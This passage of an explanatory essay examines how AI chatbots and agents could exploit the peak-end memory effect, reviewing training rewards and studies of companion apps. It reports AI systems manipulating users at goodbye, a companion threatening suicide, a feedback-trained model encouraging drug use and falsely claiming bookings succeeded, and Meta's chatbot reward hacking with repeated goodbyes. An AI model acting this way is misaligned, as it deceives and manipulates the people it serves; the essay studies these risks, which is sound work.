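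Real people forget, and peaks seem to lose influence within weeks, so the model probably exaggerates how long the trap lasts. Harris mentions fading memories as a possible refinement. But people may also learn less from a disappointing evening than they should, given the averages. Schwarz and Xu (2011) argue in *Why don't we learn from poor choices* that people's expectations, choices and memories tend to agree with one another, which makes it harder to learn from experience. Wirtz and colleagues found some support for this, as students who expected a better holiday tended to remember a better one, even after accounting for how they had felt during it.

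The model is theoretical, and neither paper fits it to real people's choices. It also treats each visit as a single number, so it can't show what happens when someone rearranges the messages within a conversation. The main analysis covers peaks but not ends, though Harris briefly simulated people who average their best and most recent experiences with an option. They behaved much like people who remember only peaks but have twice as much noise. Doubling the noise, T, from 2 to 4 would lower the woman's chance of choosing the chatbot from 73% to 62%.

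That result suggests that endings might weaken the trap when the most recent experiences are random, because good and bad ones then cancel out over time. But if a company could make every visit end well, the most recent experience would always favour the chatbot, and endings would strengthen the trap.

### Which choices are at stake

An AI system's emotional sequencing could affect at least five of a user's choices: how to rate the system, whether to accept its recommendation, whether to come back, whether to renew a subscription and whether to delegate more to it. These choices differ in how soon they follow the conversation and in what other information the user has when making them.

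Ratings are probably the easiest to influence. They take little effort to give, often come straight after the last message, and reflect the kind of overall judgement that the peak-end effect distorts. If the company uses ratings to train the system, a distorted rating also affects later conversations. But many other things influence ratings. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with 2,012 people, the four chat-based versions received overall experience ratings between 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for search. A high chatbot rating may partly reflect that people like chatting, so by itself it is poor evidence of sequencing.

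A user can accept a recommendation just as quickly, for example when the shopping agent mentions a discount immediately above the approval button. She can also check the price and the delivery date, so the ordering should matter most when the options are nearly equal or she is in a hurry. Similarly, the ending of a colonoscopy seemed to matter most to patients who had no strong medical reason to return.

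Harris's model best fits the choice to come back, because users make it repeatedly, often without much thought. This choice can easily go unmeasured in digital experiments. Xie and Li measured how students remembered the word-learning app and how many words they learned, but not whether they opened the app again. A company could easily measure this, since it already knows who returns and when.

Renewing a subscription comes later and costs money, so the user has a reason to think about more than the last chat. She may look at her bank statement or notice how rarely she has used the app. The colonoscopy trial suggests an ending may still have some influence years later, but its estimate is uncertain and it concerns one memorable procedure rather than dozens of similar conversations. A company could get around the delay by showing the renewal offer just after a particularly good conversation.

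The choice to delegate more has the largest consequences. Suppose an agent has handled small purchases for a month and now asks for permission to spend up to $500 without checking first. The user will probably think back on how those purchases went. If each report ended with good news, she may remember the month as smoother than it was. Unlike a companion's user, she can check whether the right items arrived and what they cost. A peak can also work against the agent, since one disastrous order may outweigh thirty good ones. But if she says yes, the agent will make many later purchases without asking her, and she will have fewer occasions to notice that she remembered the month too favorably.

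## How an AI system could come to arrange its peaks and endings

A chatbot could come to end most of its conversations on a high note in several ways. A designer might write this pattern into a script or prompt. Training might reward the system for how users feel when a conversation ends. Or the pattern might appear without anyone planning it, because the company keeps whichever version of the chatbot gets better ratings or more return visits. Users might not be able to tell these cases apart, but the cases differ in what people at the company intended and in the evidence each leaves.

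Suppose the woman's feelings after each of a conversation's six turns, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 3, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 9. These average 5.3 in any order. If the 9 comes first and the 3 last, the peak-end formula gives a remembered value of (9 + 3) / 2 = 6. If the 9 comes last, it gives (9 + 9) / 2 = 9. If the formula holds, changing only the order can raise the remembered value by up to three points.

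Nobody can freely reorder a real conversation, though. A kind remark about a user's phone call with her sister only works once she has mentioned the call, and a joke that cheers her up early may change how she takes everything after it. A designer or a training process has to find replies that put the best moment late, which is harder than sorting six numbers.

### Scripts and prompts

The simplest way is for a company to write the ordering into its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The prompt could include a line such as "save your warmest remark for the goodbye". Here the designer intends the ordering, perhaps out of kindness. The line itself is evidence of that intent, and there is probably a record of who added it and when.

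A designer can also build the emotional order into a model's training conversations. Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) did something like this for counselling in *EmoTrace*. They thought the help-seekers in existing training dialogues were too emotionally stable and too ready to go along with the counsellor, so they had a language model play both roles. After each exchange, a control module identified which of three emotional stages the seeker had reached (initial impact, turbulence or integration) and guided how the seeker should express emotion in the next turn. They kept only the 1,114 dialogues that covered all three stages and trained a counselling model on them.

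This script controls the seeker's feelings, and the researchers based it on an established form of therapy. But a company could use the same method to generate thousands of conversations that peak just before the goodbye, then train a companion on them. The companion's system prompt might not mention endings at all. The evidence would be in the training data and in the instructions and filters used to produce it. Weng and colleagues plot how pleasant the seekers' feelings are, on average, over the course of a dialogue, and a similar plot of the companion's training data could reveal a planned late peak.

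### Rewarding the user's final state

In reinforcement learning, a model takes an action, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method suits emotional support because there is rarely one correct reply for a model to copy.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, describe a clear version of the method:

1. A second language model plays the user. It has a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention.
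2. The model in training replies. The simulated user works out how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score from 0 to 100 and writes its next message.
3. The conversation continues for up to ten turns, but stops early if the simulated user reaches its emotional goal or the score falls to zero.
4. The reward for the whole conversation is the last emotion score divided by 100.
5. The training algorithm makes the replies from high-reward conversations more likely, and the process starts again with new conversations.

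This is a final-state reward, a training signal that scores a conversation by the user's condition when it ends. If the numbers for the woman's six feelings were the emotion scores multiplied by ten, the reward would be 0.9 if the conversation ended on the 9 and 0.3 if it ended on the 3.

The training raised a small open model's score from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that, like the training, scores the simulated user's final emotion. That was close to the scores of the best commercial models tested at the time. The share of conversations that ended with a score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%.

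Researchers still train models with rewards based on the emotional outcome of a conversation, scored once it is over. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue*, and also focus training on situations that the model handles well only about half the time. Their model's score on a benchmark of final emotion rose from 53.87 to 79.24, about seven points more than with the same kind of training without this focus.

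### Which reply gets the credit

A single score at the end of a conversation provides little information about which replies helped. If an eight-turn conversation scores well, a basic training algorithm makes all eight replies more likely, including one that upset the user halfway through.

*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,222 scenarios in which a simulated user has one score for negative emotion and another for its relationship with the model. Only the final values count towards the result, where 0 means no change, +100 a realistic good outcome and −100 a clear failure. A small model scored −22.4 before training and −4.9 after training on the final result alone. It reached +22.4 when the researchers also used the change after each reply to divide the credit among replies.

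They share it out by subtracting the conversation's average change from the change after each reply. Suppose the woman's mood is 3 before the first reply and then goes 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 9. The changes are 0, +1, +1, 0, +1 and +3, which average +1, so the adjustments are −1, 0, 0, −1, 0 and +2. The last reply gets extra credit and two others lose some, but the adjustments add up to zero, so the total reward for the conversation still depends only on its final state. Without the subtraction, the model reached only +10.0.

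Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply for how much closer it brings the user to a fully supported state. This sounds as if it should value the whole conversation and not only the ending. But if the improvements are simply added up, everything in the middle cancels. Writing s₀ for the user's state at the start and s₁ to s₆ for the state after each turn:

(s₁ − s₀) + (s₂ − s₁) + … + (s₆ − s₅) = s₆ − s₀

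In the example, the changes add up to 6, which is the woman's final 9 minus her initial 3. If the same six feelings come in the opposite order (9, 6, 5, 5, 4, 3), the changes are +6, −3, −1, 0, −1 and −1, and the total reward is 0. Since the system can't change how she felt before the conversation, the total reward for undiscounted one-turn improvements depends only on how she feels at the end.

Two of the methods that Zhang and colleagues use for comparison add up improvements in this way. MICA itself discounts future improvements by 5% per turn, so the intermediate states don't fully cancel out and still affect the reward. This small discount can make a long conversation's reward depend much less on its ending. For the first reply in a six-turn conversation, the final state carries 77% of the weight (0.95 to the fifth power). In a 30-turn conversation, the longest that MICA allowed, it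 carries only 23%, and the rest is spread over the earlier turns. MICA also gives separate credit for each reply's immediate effect.

The discount and the extra credit were meant to improve learning, and they seem to have done so. A small model's score on the main test rose from 15.7 to 58.2 with them, compared with 28.2 under a standard algorithm that used the undiscounted total.

### NeMo's objective and results

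Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, state the focus on the final turn most explicitly. The objective of their system, NeMo, is:

J(π) = E[(r_T^emo, r_T^cog)]

Here π is the model's way of choosing replies, and E means the average over many conversations. The two r terms are the user's scores at the final turn, T, for emotional relief and for cognitive growth, such as seeing a problem differently or becoming ready to act on it. As in the sum above, the starting scores are fixed, so maximizing improvement means maximizing the final scores.

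To estimate a single reply's effect, the researchers returned the simulated user to its state at that point, let the conversation continue for a couple of turns, and measured how much the two scores had changed. Looking two turns ahead worked best, because one turn was too short to capture delayed effects and three added too much noise from later replies.

NeMo then weights the two scores by what the user needs at the time. A very upset user mostly needs comfort, while a calmer one can use advice. When one score rises and the other falls, NeMo weights them equally, so that a gain on the favoured score can't easily hide harm on the other.

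| Version | Emotional relief | Cognitive growth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 61.12 | 56.69 | 58.91 |
| RLVER | 73.95 | 59.81 | 66.88 |
| NeMo without the look-ahead | 83.21 | 67.65 | 75.43 |
| NeMo with fixed equal weights | 83.89 | 65.12 | 74.51 |
| NeMo | 88.86 | 69.31 | 79.09 |

These scores come from the same simulator used to train NeMo, which gives NeMo an advantage over RLVER. The gap narrowed with simulated users whose needs shifted in unfamiliar ways, where NeMo scored 73.35 and RLVER 69.85. Four human annotators also compared complete conversations and preferred NeMo's on most of the qualities they judged.

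NeMo's training encourages it to offer comfort first and advice later. This emotional sequencing is benign because advice that comes too early can make a distressed person defensive, so the order improves the conversation itself as well as the person's memory of it.

### How far this is from exploiting memory

RLVER, EIBench, MICA and NeMo try to build systems that help people, and train them largely on simulated users, who don't pay for subscriptions or look back on last week's chats. None of the four rewards peaks. A conversation that reaches 9 in the middle and ends at 6 earns the same final-state reward as one that peaks and ends at 6, although the peak-end formula gives them 7.5 and 6.

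There is also a good argument for rewarding the final state. Rewarding a system for the user's average mood would encourage it to avoid painful subjects. The woman might feel worse for several turns while she talks about the quarrel with her sister, but better afterwards because she talked about it. A final-state reward would not penalize the system for those turns.

Whether a final-state reward is a good one depends on what produced the high final score. The user may have worked through a problem, or the last message may only have been very nice. In the simulators, the emotional state carries over from turn to turn, so real help early on should usually raise the final score. But an undiscounted final-state reward is the same whether the comfort arrives in the second turn or the tenth, as long as the simulated user hasn't left by then. A benchmark that scores only the final state can't distinguish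 these cases either.

The approach would be more worrying in a companion app. In Charm, one of EIBench's four scene types, the model has to start a conversation with a stranger and build rapport. Training raised the small model's score on these scenes from +14.6 to +37.8. The score was 8.2 points lower when a model from a different family simulated the user, so part of the gain probably comes from fitting the particular simulator used in training. A company that trained a companion on scenes like these would be rewarding it for how close users feel to it when the chat ends.

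The developers in that case would have intended users to leave happy and attached, but may not have thought about memory. An investigator might find nothing about endings in the system prompt. The evidence would be in the reward formula and the training records, because the behaviour is spread across the model's billions of numerical weights and nobody can read it directly from them.

### Ratings after the chat

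Many services ask users to rate a conversation once it is over. The user answers by looking back over the whole chat, so the rating measures remembered value and should be higher when the 9 comes last. (Ratings collected during the chat would come closer to experienced value.)

A company that trains on such ratings therefore rewards good endings without having to define a good ending. It also rewards peaks, which final-state rewards do not capture. The people involved may only want satisfied customers, and they leave no record of a decision about ordering, only their choice of measure and a record of which versions scored best.

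In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, when the user wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded this, it learned to recognise them from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often detected no problem. Using another AI model to filter out bad training conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

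Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble, and their conversations lasted only one or two turns, so their study isn't evidence about peaks and endings. It does show that training can produce a tactic nobody asked for if some users reward it.

Meta has since tried something similar with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart reactions that people can add to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Then they compared the versions on at least a million prompts each:

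| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| High | +28% | 2.8% |

The chatbot had started saying goodbye more often, and both new versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues trace this to people often using hearts to close a conversation on a warm note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing what the reward was supposed to encourage.

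This is good evidence that training on real users' reactions can change how conversations end, and nobody at Meta seems to have wanted the change. But the model learned only crude habits. It picked up phrases that go with happy endings, and it sometimes ended conversations for no reason, the opposite of a companion app trying to delay a goodbye. Saving a meaningful moment for last would be much harder to learn from a heart on a single message, and a rating of the whole chat would be a better signal.

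### Return visits

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were correlated with return visits. When the share of replies with hearts on a person's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. Other companies optimise directly for return visits.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how Slingshot AI revises the system prompt of Ash, its mental-health support chatbot. AI agents study recent conversations, form hypotheses about what could go better and write new versions of the prompt. Clinical experts review the candidates. The company then tests up to three on real users for about 48 hours, excludes any that do worse on checks for safety and flattery, and keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day. If none beats the current prompt, that prompt stays.

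After eight rounds, next-day return had risen by an estimated 13.2% from the start. The raw figure of 29.4% is too high because a company that always picks the best result also picks some results that were high by luck. Only two of the eight rounds were convincing on their own.

The company has sensible reasons for using return visits. It logs them automatically, while symptom questionnaires take effort and many people don't complete them. Users who engaged more with Ash also tended to improve more on a standard depression questionnaire, although that doesn't prove the extra use helped them.

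A good ending could, however, have a large effect on next-day return, because a 48-hour test is over before the memory of the ending has faded much. If one candidate prompt led to warmer endings and more people came back as a result, the company would keep it. The company couldn't tell from the return rate alone whether people came back because Ash had helped them or because the last few minutes had been pleasant. Measuring return after a month would be less sensitive to endings, but also slower and more expensive.

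The Ash method leaves unusually clear evidence because it produces a prompt that people can read. No reviewer edited a candidate by hand during the eight rounds, so any line about endings in such a prompt would be a script that people had approved without writing it.

When a company changes the model itself, there may be no such line to find. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes social chat models whose developers test every update on real users, measuring how many people engage and how much. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta predicts engagement before such a test. On 113 comparisons between versions, the method scored 81.1% on a combined measure of accuracy, against 34.3% for the raw prediction it builds on, and it never got the direction of an effect wrong. Meta uses it to choose between versions of a model during training and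 to tune system prompts. A company with such a tool can discard less engaging versions before any user sees them, so fewer of its choices will show up in the records of live tests.

### Agents that shop

With a shopping agent, the user makes some of her choices during the conversation, before she has any memory of the whole of it.

Suppose a shopping agent shows a user three kettles. One is overpriced, one won't arrive for two weeks, and one is cheap with good reviews. If the good kettle comes last, it may look even better after two disappointments, and she is looking at it when she decides. Those are effects of contrast and timing, while the peak-end effect comes later, when she remembers the shopping as having gone well and considers letting the agent choose for her next time. The order could therefore influence both decisions, in different ways, and a test that recorded only which kettle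 she bought would not detect its effect on the second.

Apparently no one has published a test of how shopping agents order their options or how the order affects people's memory of the purchase. The commercial incentive clearly exists, though. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) reports a trial of an AI sales avatar on Taobao Live, a Chinese livestream shopping service, with almost two million visitors. The main measure was how many product pages people opened, and the new system did better. The trial compared two complete systems and didn't isolate the order of products. But if some order leads people to open more pages, a company that selects for page views will tend to keep it, whether or not it helps shoppers choose well. A seller could also instruct its agent to show the most profitable item last, in which case the instruction would be in the prompt.

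### Agents that report back

An agent that has finished its work has to tell the user what happened, and some of the news may be bad. Suppose the woman's agent has three things to report. It found a hotel for $60 less than she expected (which feels like an 8), booked a restaurant (a 6), and missed the deadline for a $90 refund (a 2).

- If the refund comes last, the formula gives (8 + 2) / 2 = 5.
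- If the refund comes first and the hotel last, it gives (8 + 8) / 2 = 8.
- If the restaurant comes first, the refund second and the hotel last, it also gives 8.

Many people would want the refund first, because they might still be able to do something about it. Putting it in the middle gives the same remembered value but makes it easier for a hurried reader to miss. A company that looked only at ratings would have no reason to prefer the more useful report. (If the missed refund is the most intense moment, it becomes the peak, and no order can keep it out of the formula.)

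Williams and colleagues found a more extreme response to the same pressure. Their booking assistant sometimes got a tool error that the user couldn't see, and simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether she wanted to visit New York in such weather. Moving bad news to a less noticeable place is much milder, but checks for false statements wouldn't catch it because every sentence stays true.

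*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a booking and information assistant trained with two rewards, one for the user's emotion after each reply and one for completing the task. In conversations with paid participants, 22.2% of its chats had a warm closing, compared with 10.2% for a version without the emotional training. Participants also rated their feelings slightly higher after chatting with the emotionally trained version, at 4.22 out of 5 compared with 4.05.

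This training did not specifically reward endings, so the warm closings look like a by-product. They may not explain the better ratings, because the trained assistant also asked for clarification more often, and slightly more participants said it had given them everything they needed (91% compared with 88%). People who got what they wanted may also say goodbye more warmly and get a warm reply. The study has too few ratings to separate these explanations, with fewer than a hundred for each version.

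In simulated conversations, Feng and colleagues also tried the emotional reward without the task-completion reward. The simulated users became happier, but the share of successful tasks fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, and the assistant made more factual errors. With a different underlying model, the same reward raised success slightly, from 47.2% to 49.8%, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. When it does occur, a user who judges an agent by how pleasant its conversations are may not notice the decline in performance.

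An agent's bookings, payments and error messages usually leave a log, and anyone with access to it can compare the actual events with the agent's report, including the order in which it presented them. A companion chat has a transcript that shows the order of the messages, but no separate record of events to compare it with.

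## What has been measured in companion and chatbot conversations

Much of the research on how companion chats end concerns apps that try to stop users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2026) points out that people often say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, which gives the app a last chance to change their minds. De Freitas and his colleagues first studied users of three companion apps and found that nearly a quarter announced they were leaving, more often after longer conversations.

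### Goodbyes in six apps

The researchers then tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. They exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot, told it something like "I think I'll log off now" and recorded its reply. They did this 200 times for each app, and two people classified the replies.

| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
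| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps average 37.4%. Including Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellness, would lower the average to 31%. A figure of 43% also circulates and seems to come from an earlier draft. It may exclude Chai, since the other four manipulative apps average 43.4%. The later figure of 37.4% is the better one to use, and Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) gives it as "more than 37 percent".

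Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon, 21% implied that the chatbot would suffer if she left, 20% pressed her to answer a question, and 16% hinted at something she would miss. In 13%, the chatbot described physically holding her back, and in 3% it carried on as if she hadn't said goodbye. The figures total more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

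The researchers sent all the goodbyes themselves, using new accounts or fresh conversations. The audit therefore shows that manipulation can start within minutes, but not how the apps treat somebody who has used them for a year. It also can't show whether anyone at the companies wanted these replies, since a model playing a clingy character might produce them without specific instructions.

### How people responded

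To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion chatbot they had built on GPT-4, and then told them to say goodbye. Jessie gave each person one of six replies, chosen at random, and the person could leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies, with the neutral reply made plainer, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

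| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply kept people chatting longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette reports an increase of up to 14-fold, which fits the rise in messages after a reply that hinted at "one more thing". The increase looks so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost no messages. People who got the hint stayed about six times as long, or 82 seconds longer.

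Some of this increase is close to automatic. Someone told there is one more thing has to reply to find out what it is, while "Goodbye and take care" needs no answer. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may have been less eager to leave than a user who needs to sleep. Still, because they were assigned to messages at random, it is clear that the wording of a single final message changed what they did next.

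The extra time was not especially pleasant. The researchers examined 250 conversations in which people had continued after a manipulative reply. People repeated that they wanted to leave in 75% of these conversations, answered politely in 43%, with some reassuring the chatbot as they left, and reacted negatively in about 15%.

Participants also rated how they had felt when Jessie replied to their goodbye. Curiosity helped explain why the hint of "one more thing" worked, and anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five manipulative replies, often to tell Jessie off. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. But people gave these ratings after the extra chatting, so the evidence about their motives is weaker than the evidence that they stayed.

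Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The hint worked about equally well in both cases. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, while people's expectation that they would enjoy continuing stayed at around 57. So the tactic doesn't depend on a long relationship, at least when it works through curiosity. A tactic that relies on guilt might become stronger as users grow more attached. (The three experiments had 3,458 participants after exclusions, although summaries often give 3,300.)

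### The cost to companies

The last column of the table suggests that some tactics could drive customers away. When the app claimed to need the user or to hold her back, it made people much more likely to say they would stop using it, more willing to warn others and more inclined to think the company deserved to be sued. Pressing for an answer had a smaller effect on willingness to quit or warn others, and no clear effect on whether people thought the company deserved to be sued. People were reacting to a two-line exchange with a fictional app, so the results don't show how many customers would actually leave.

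The hint of "one more thing" had the largest effect on engagement and no measurable negative effect on the answers to any of these questions. A company that tested which replies kept users longest after a goodbye would presumably choose it. Yet it made up only about 6% of the replies from the five apps that used manipulation, which suggests that in 2025 the companies weren't systematically optimising farewells to keep users longer, though they may have started since.

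In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas says that people are bad at noticing manipulation when it takes this form. In the experiment with written exchanges, however, readers rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app. A tactic is probably easier to spot in two lines of somebody else's conversation than in one's own.

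De Freitas has since reported that people who perceive manipulative intent are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) calls this "an important cognitive defense" but doesn't give the size of the effect. This defence could matter a lot because the most effective tactic relies on curiosity. But it only works if users suspect manipulation, and a warm goodnight gives them much less reason to do so than a chatbot that tries to stop them from leaving.

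### Delaying an exit or improving a memory

Manipulative farewells and peak-end sequencing both use the end of a conversation. A manipulative farewell is meant to keep the user from leaving, and often makes the ending worse, whereas peak-end sequencing makes the ending better so that the user remembers the conversation fondly and comes back later.

The woman rated her Thursday evening 3, 4, 5 and 8. If she leaves after the 8, the peak-end formula gives a remembered value of 8. If the chatbot instead replies to her goodnight by begging her to stay, and she finds this unpleasant and rates it 2, the remembered value falls to (8 + 2) / 2 = 5. In the experiment with Jessie, begging kept people for an average of 26 extra seconds. For a company that wanted her back the next day, that extra time would not be worth the drop in remembered value.

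The tactic a company ends up with may therefore depend on what it measures. Selecting for session length favours farewells that keep the user talking, while pleasant farewells do better if the company selects for next-day return, as Slingshot AI does with Ash. A company could also combine the two by making the "one more thing" a thoughtful compliment, which would both delay the goodbye and improve the ending.

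The farewell experiments show that emotional timing at the end of a chat can change behaviour, but they don't test the peak-end effect. They didn't measure how participants remembered the whole conversation or whether they came back. They also varied what the last message said, whereas a test of sequencing would reorder the same messages. Participants reported a stronger intention to quit after an unpleasant farewell, as the peak-end effect would predict, but they may simply have disliked the chatbot's rudeness.

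### Longer relationships with companions

Interviews can cover months of use, unlike a 15-minute experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The companions repeatedly coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up.

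The evidence includes excerpts as well as memories. But Chen and Hiniker recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had already posted about their relationships, so the interviews can't show how common such behaviour is. They suggest that the tactics aren't limited to goodbyes. When a companion escalates a relationship, it may also create the kind of intense moment that later dominates a memory, though the interviews don't test whether these moments brought anyone back.

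For *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), Juneja and Lomidze created nine personas, including people with depression, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. A language model played each persona in conversations with Replika, which produced 1,674 pairs of messages. The researchers judged 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, often because the chatbot went along with something dangerous. The share reached 62.5% when personas with eating disorders discussed ways to compensate for eating.

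They also used a classifier to identify the main emotion in every message. Replika mostly expressed curiosity (39.8%) and caring (20.7%), while anger, annoyance and remorse each appeared in fewer than 1% of its replies. If users' feelings were equally uniform, the order of a conversation would matter little, because its emotional peak, end and average would be nearly the same.

That reading would be too reassuring, because the classifier labelled the type of emotion in Replika's messages, not its strength or how a person would feel on reading them. "Caring" could cover both a routine "take care" and a message that moves the user deeply. Juneja and Lomidze didn't analyse timing, but their data could be used for a first check of whether caring replies cluster near the end of conversations. The check would be limited because each scenario stopped after at most 15 turns and didn't have to end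 with a natural goodbye.

### First, middle and last messages

Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 334 people each hold three conversations of about five minutes with a GPT-4 chatbot, on random topics ranging from gratitude to depression. After each conversation, people rated how happy they were at that moment, from 0 to 100. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. The people who chatted were happier afterwards than those who wrote, especially when the topic was painful.

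The researchers suspected that people's happiness depended on how the tone of their own messages compared with the expected tone. They had GPT-4 score each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive) and used the scores to calculate its "surprise", which is the distance from the neutral score of 5 for a person's first message and the distance from the first message's score for every later one.

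Suppose a user's four messages score 3, 4, 6 and 7. The first surprise is 3 − 5 = −2. The others are +1, +3 and +4, and the model averages the two in the middle to get +2. It then estimates a separate weight for each part:

| Part of the conversation | Weight in predicting happiness | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 2.20 | 0.29 |
| Middle messages | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Last message | 0.97 | 0.27 |

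The first and last messages clearly predicted happiness, while the result for the middle could be due to chance. This is only weak evidence of an end effect, because the first message has by far the largest weight and the difference between the last message and the middle ones is small compared with the uncertainty in both estimates. People wrote the first message before the chatbot had replied, so it mostly reflects the topic and mood they brought with them, which a company can't rearrange.

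Heffner and colleagues weren't testing the peak-end effect. Their model has no term for an emotional peak, and averaging the middle messages would hide one. They also asked people how happy they were at that moment, so it isn't surprising that the last message resembled their mood a few seconds later. Asking how good the conversation had been would come closer to measuring remembered value. They randomised the order of topics across the three conversations, but not the order of emotional moments within each one.

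In their data, the chatbot was on average more positive than the user in 90% of cases. In conversations about negative topics, users gradually adopted its tone, so their messages became more positive towards the end. A cheerful chatbot talking to a sad person will often produce a rising emotional curve without anyone planning it. A rising curve in a company's transcripts would therefore be weak evidence of deliberate sequencing.

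### Later preferences

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned the partner at random, so many people didn't get the one they had chosen. After chatting for five minutes, participants said which they would choose next time. The analysis covers 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and one with Claude Opus 4.6.

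Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The gap appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human.

Most of this gap seems to come from people who talked to a human stranger and then became more willing to do it again, rather than from people who came to prefer AI after five minutes with one. The sizes of the groups imply that about 68% of the people who talked to an AI had wanted one from the start, so their preference for AI rose by only two or three percentage points. Among those who talked to a human, preference for AI fell by about 17 points, from 62%.

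Changes in preference also didn't always match ratings. People who had initially chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. Those who had wanted a human generally didn't, although they were somewhat more satisfied with the AI. Even so, talking to the AI made them more likely to choose AI next time than talking to a human did. A test of sequencing that relied on ratings alone could therefore miss an effect on choice.

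Because asking people straight after a chat might capture only a temporary reaction, Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI. In it, 981 people were meant to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This makes it more plausible that emotional conversations have lasting effects on choice, but the study doesn't show whether the effect came from the best moments, the endings or just a month of personal conversations.

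In a shorter study, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the model had access to earlier sessions, another had information from a survey, and a third had no personal information. People felt slightly closer to the model after each session, and the increase was about the same in all three groups, which suggests that repetition was an important factor. They also came to see the model as more competent and more useful.

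People noticed the personalisation but didn't feel closer as a result, which is somewhat surprising if a chatbot with a memory can easily create powerful personal moments. The model that remembered earlier sessions may have drawn out more personal information, which could give it better material over time, but five days might be too short to see the benefit.

Akbulut and colleagues' study provides little evidence about return visits, because the researchers paid people to come back every day, sent reminders and analysed only those who completed all five sessions. In a pilot with 119 people, the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of conversations, so they sensibly instructed it not to in the main study. The main results therefore come from a model whose instructions discouraged emotional peaks. The pilot also suggests that a model can escalate emotion without being designed to.

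Because closeness grows steadily over time, users who felt closer a week after a company introduced warmer endings might have felt closer anyway. To test the effect of sequencing, the company would need a comparison group with the same number of sessions but a different emotional order.

### What comes before a decision

*The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (Pilli and Nallur, 2025) tested whether the earlier part of a chatbot conversation affects a decision made later in the same chat. The 756 participants first either answered simple yes-or-no questions or compared options that required arithmetic and memory. The chatbot then asked them to choose between two jobs, investments or budgets, sometimes presenting one option as the existing arrangement.

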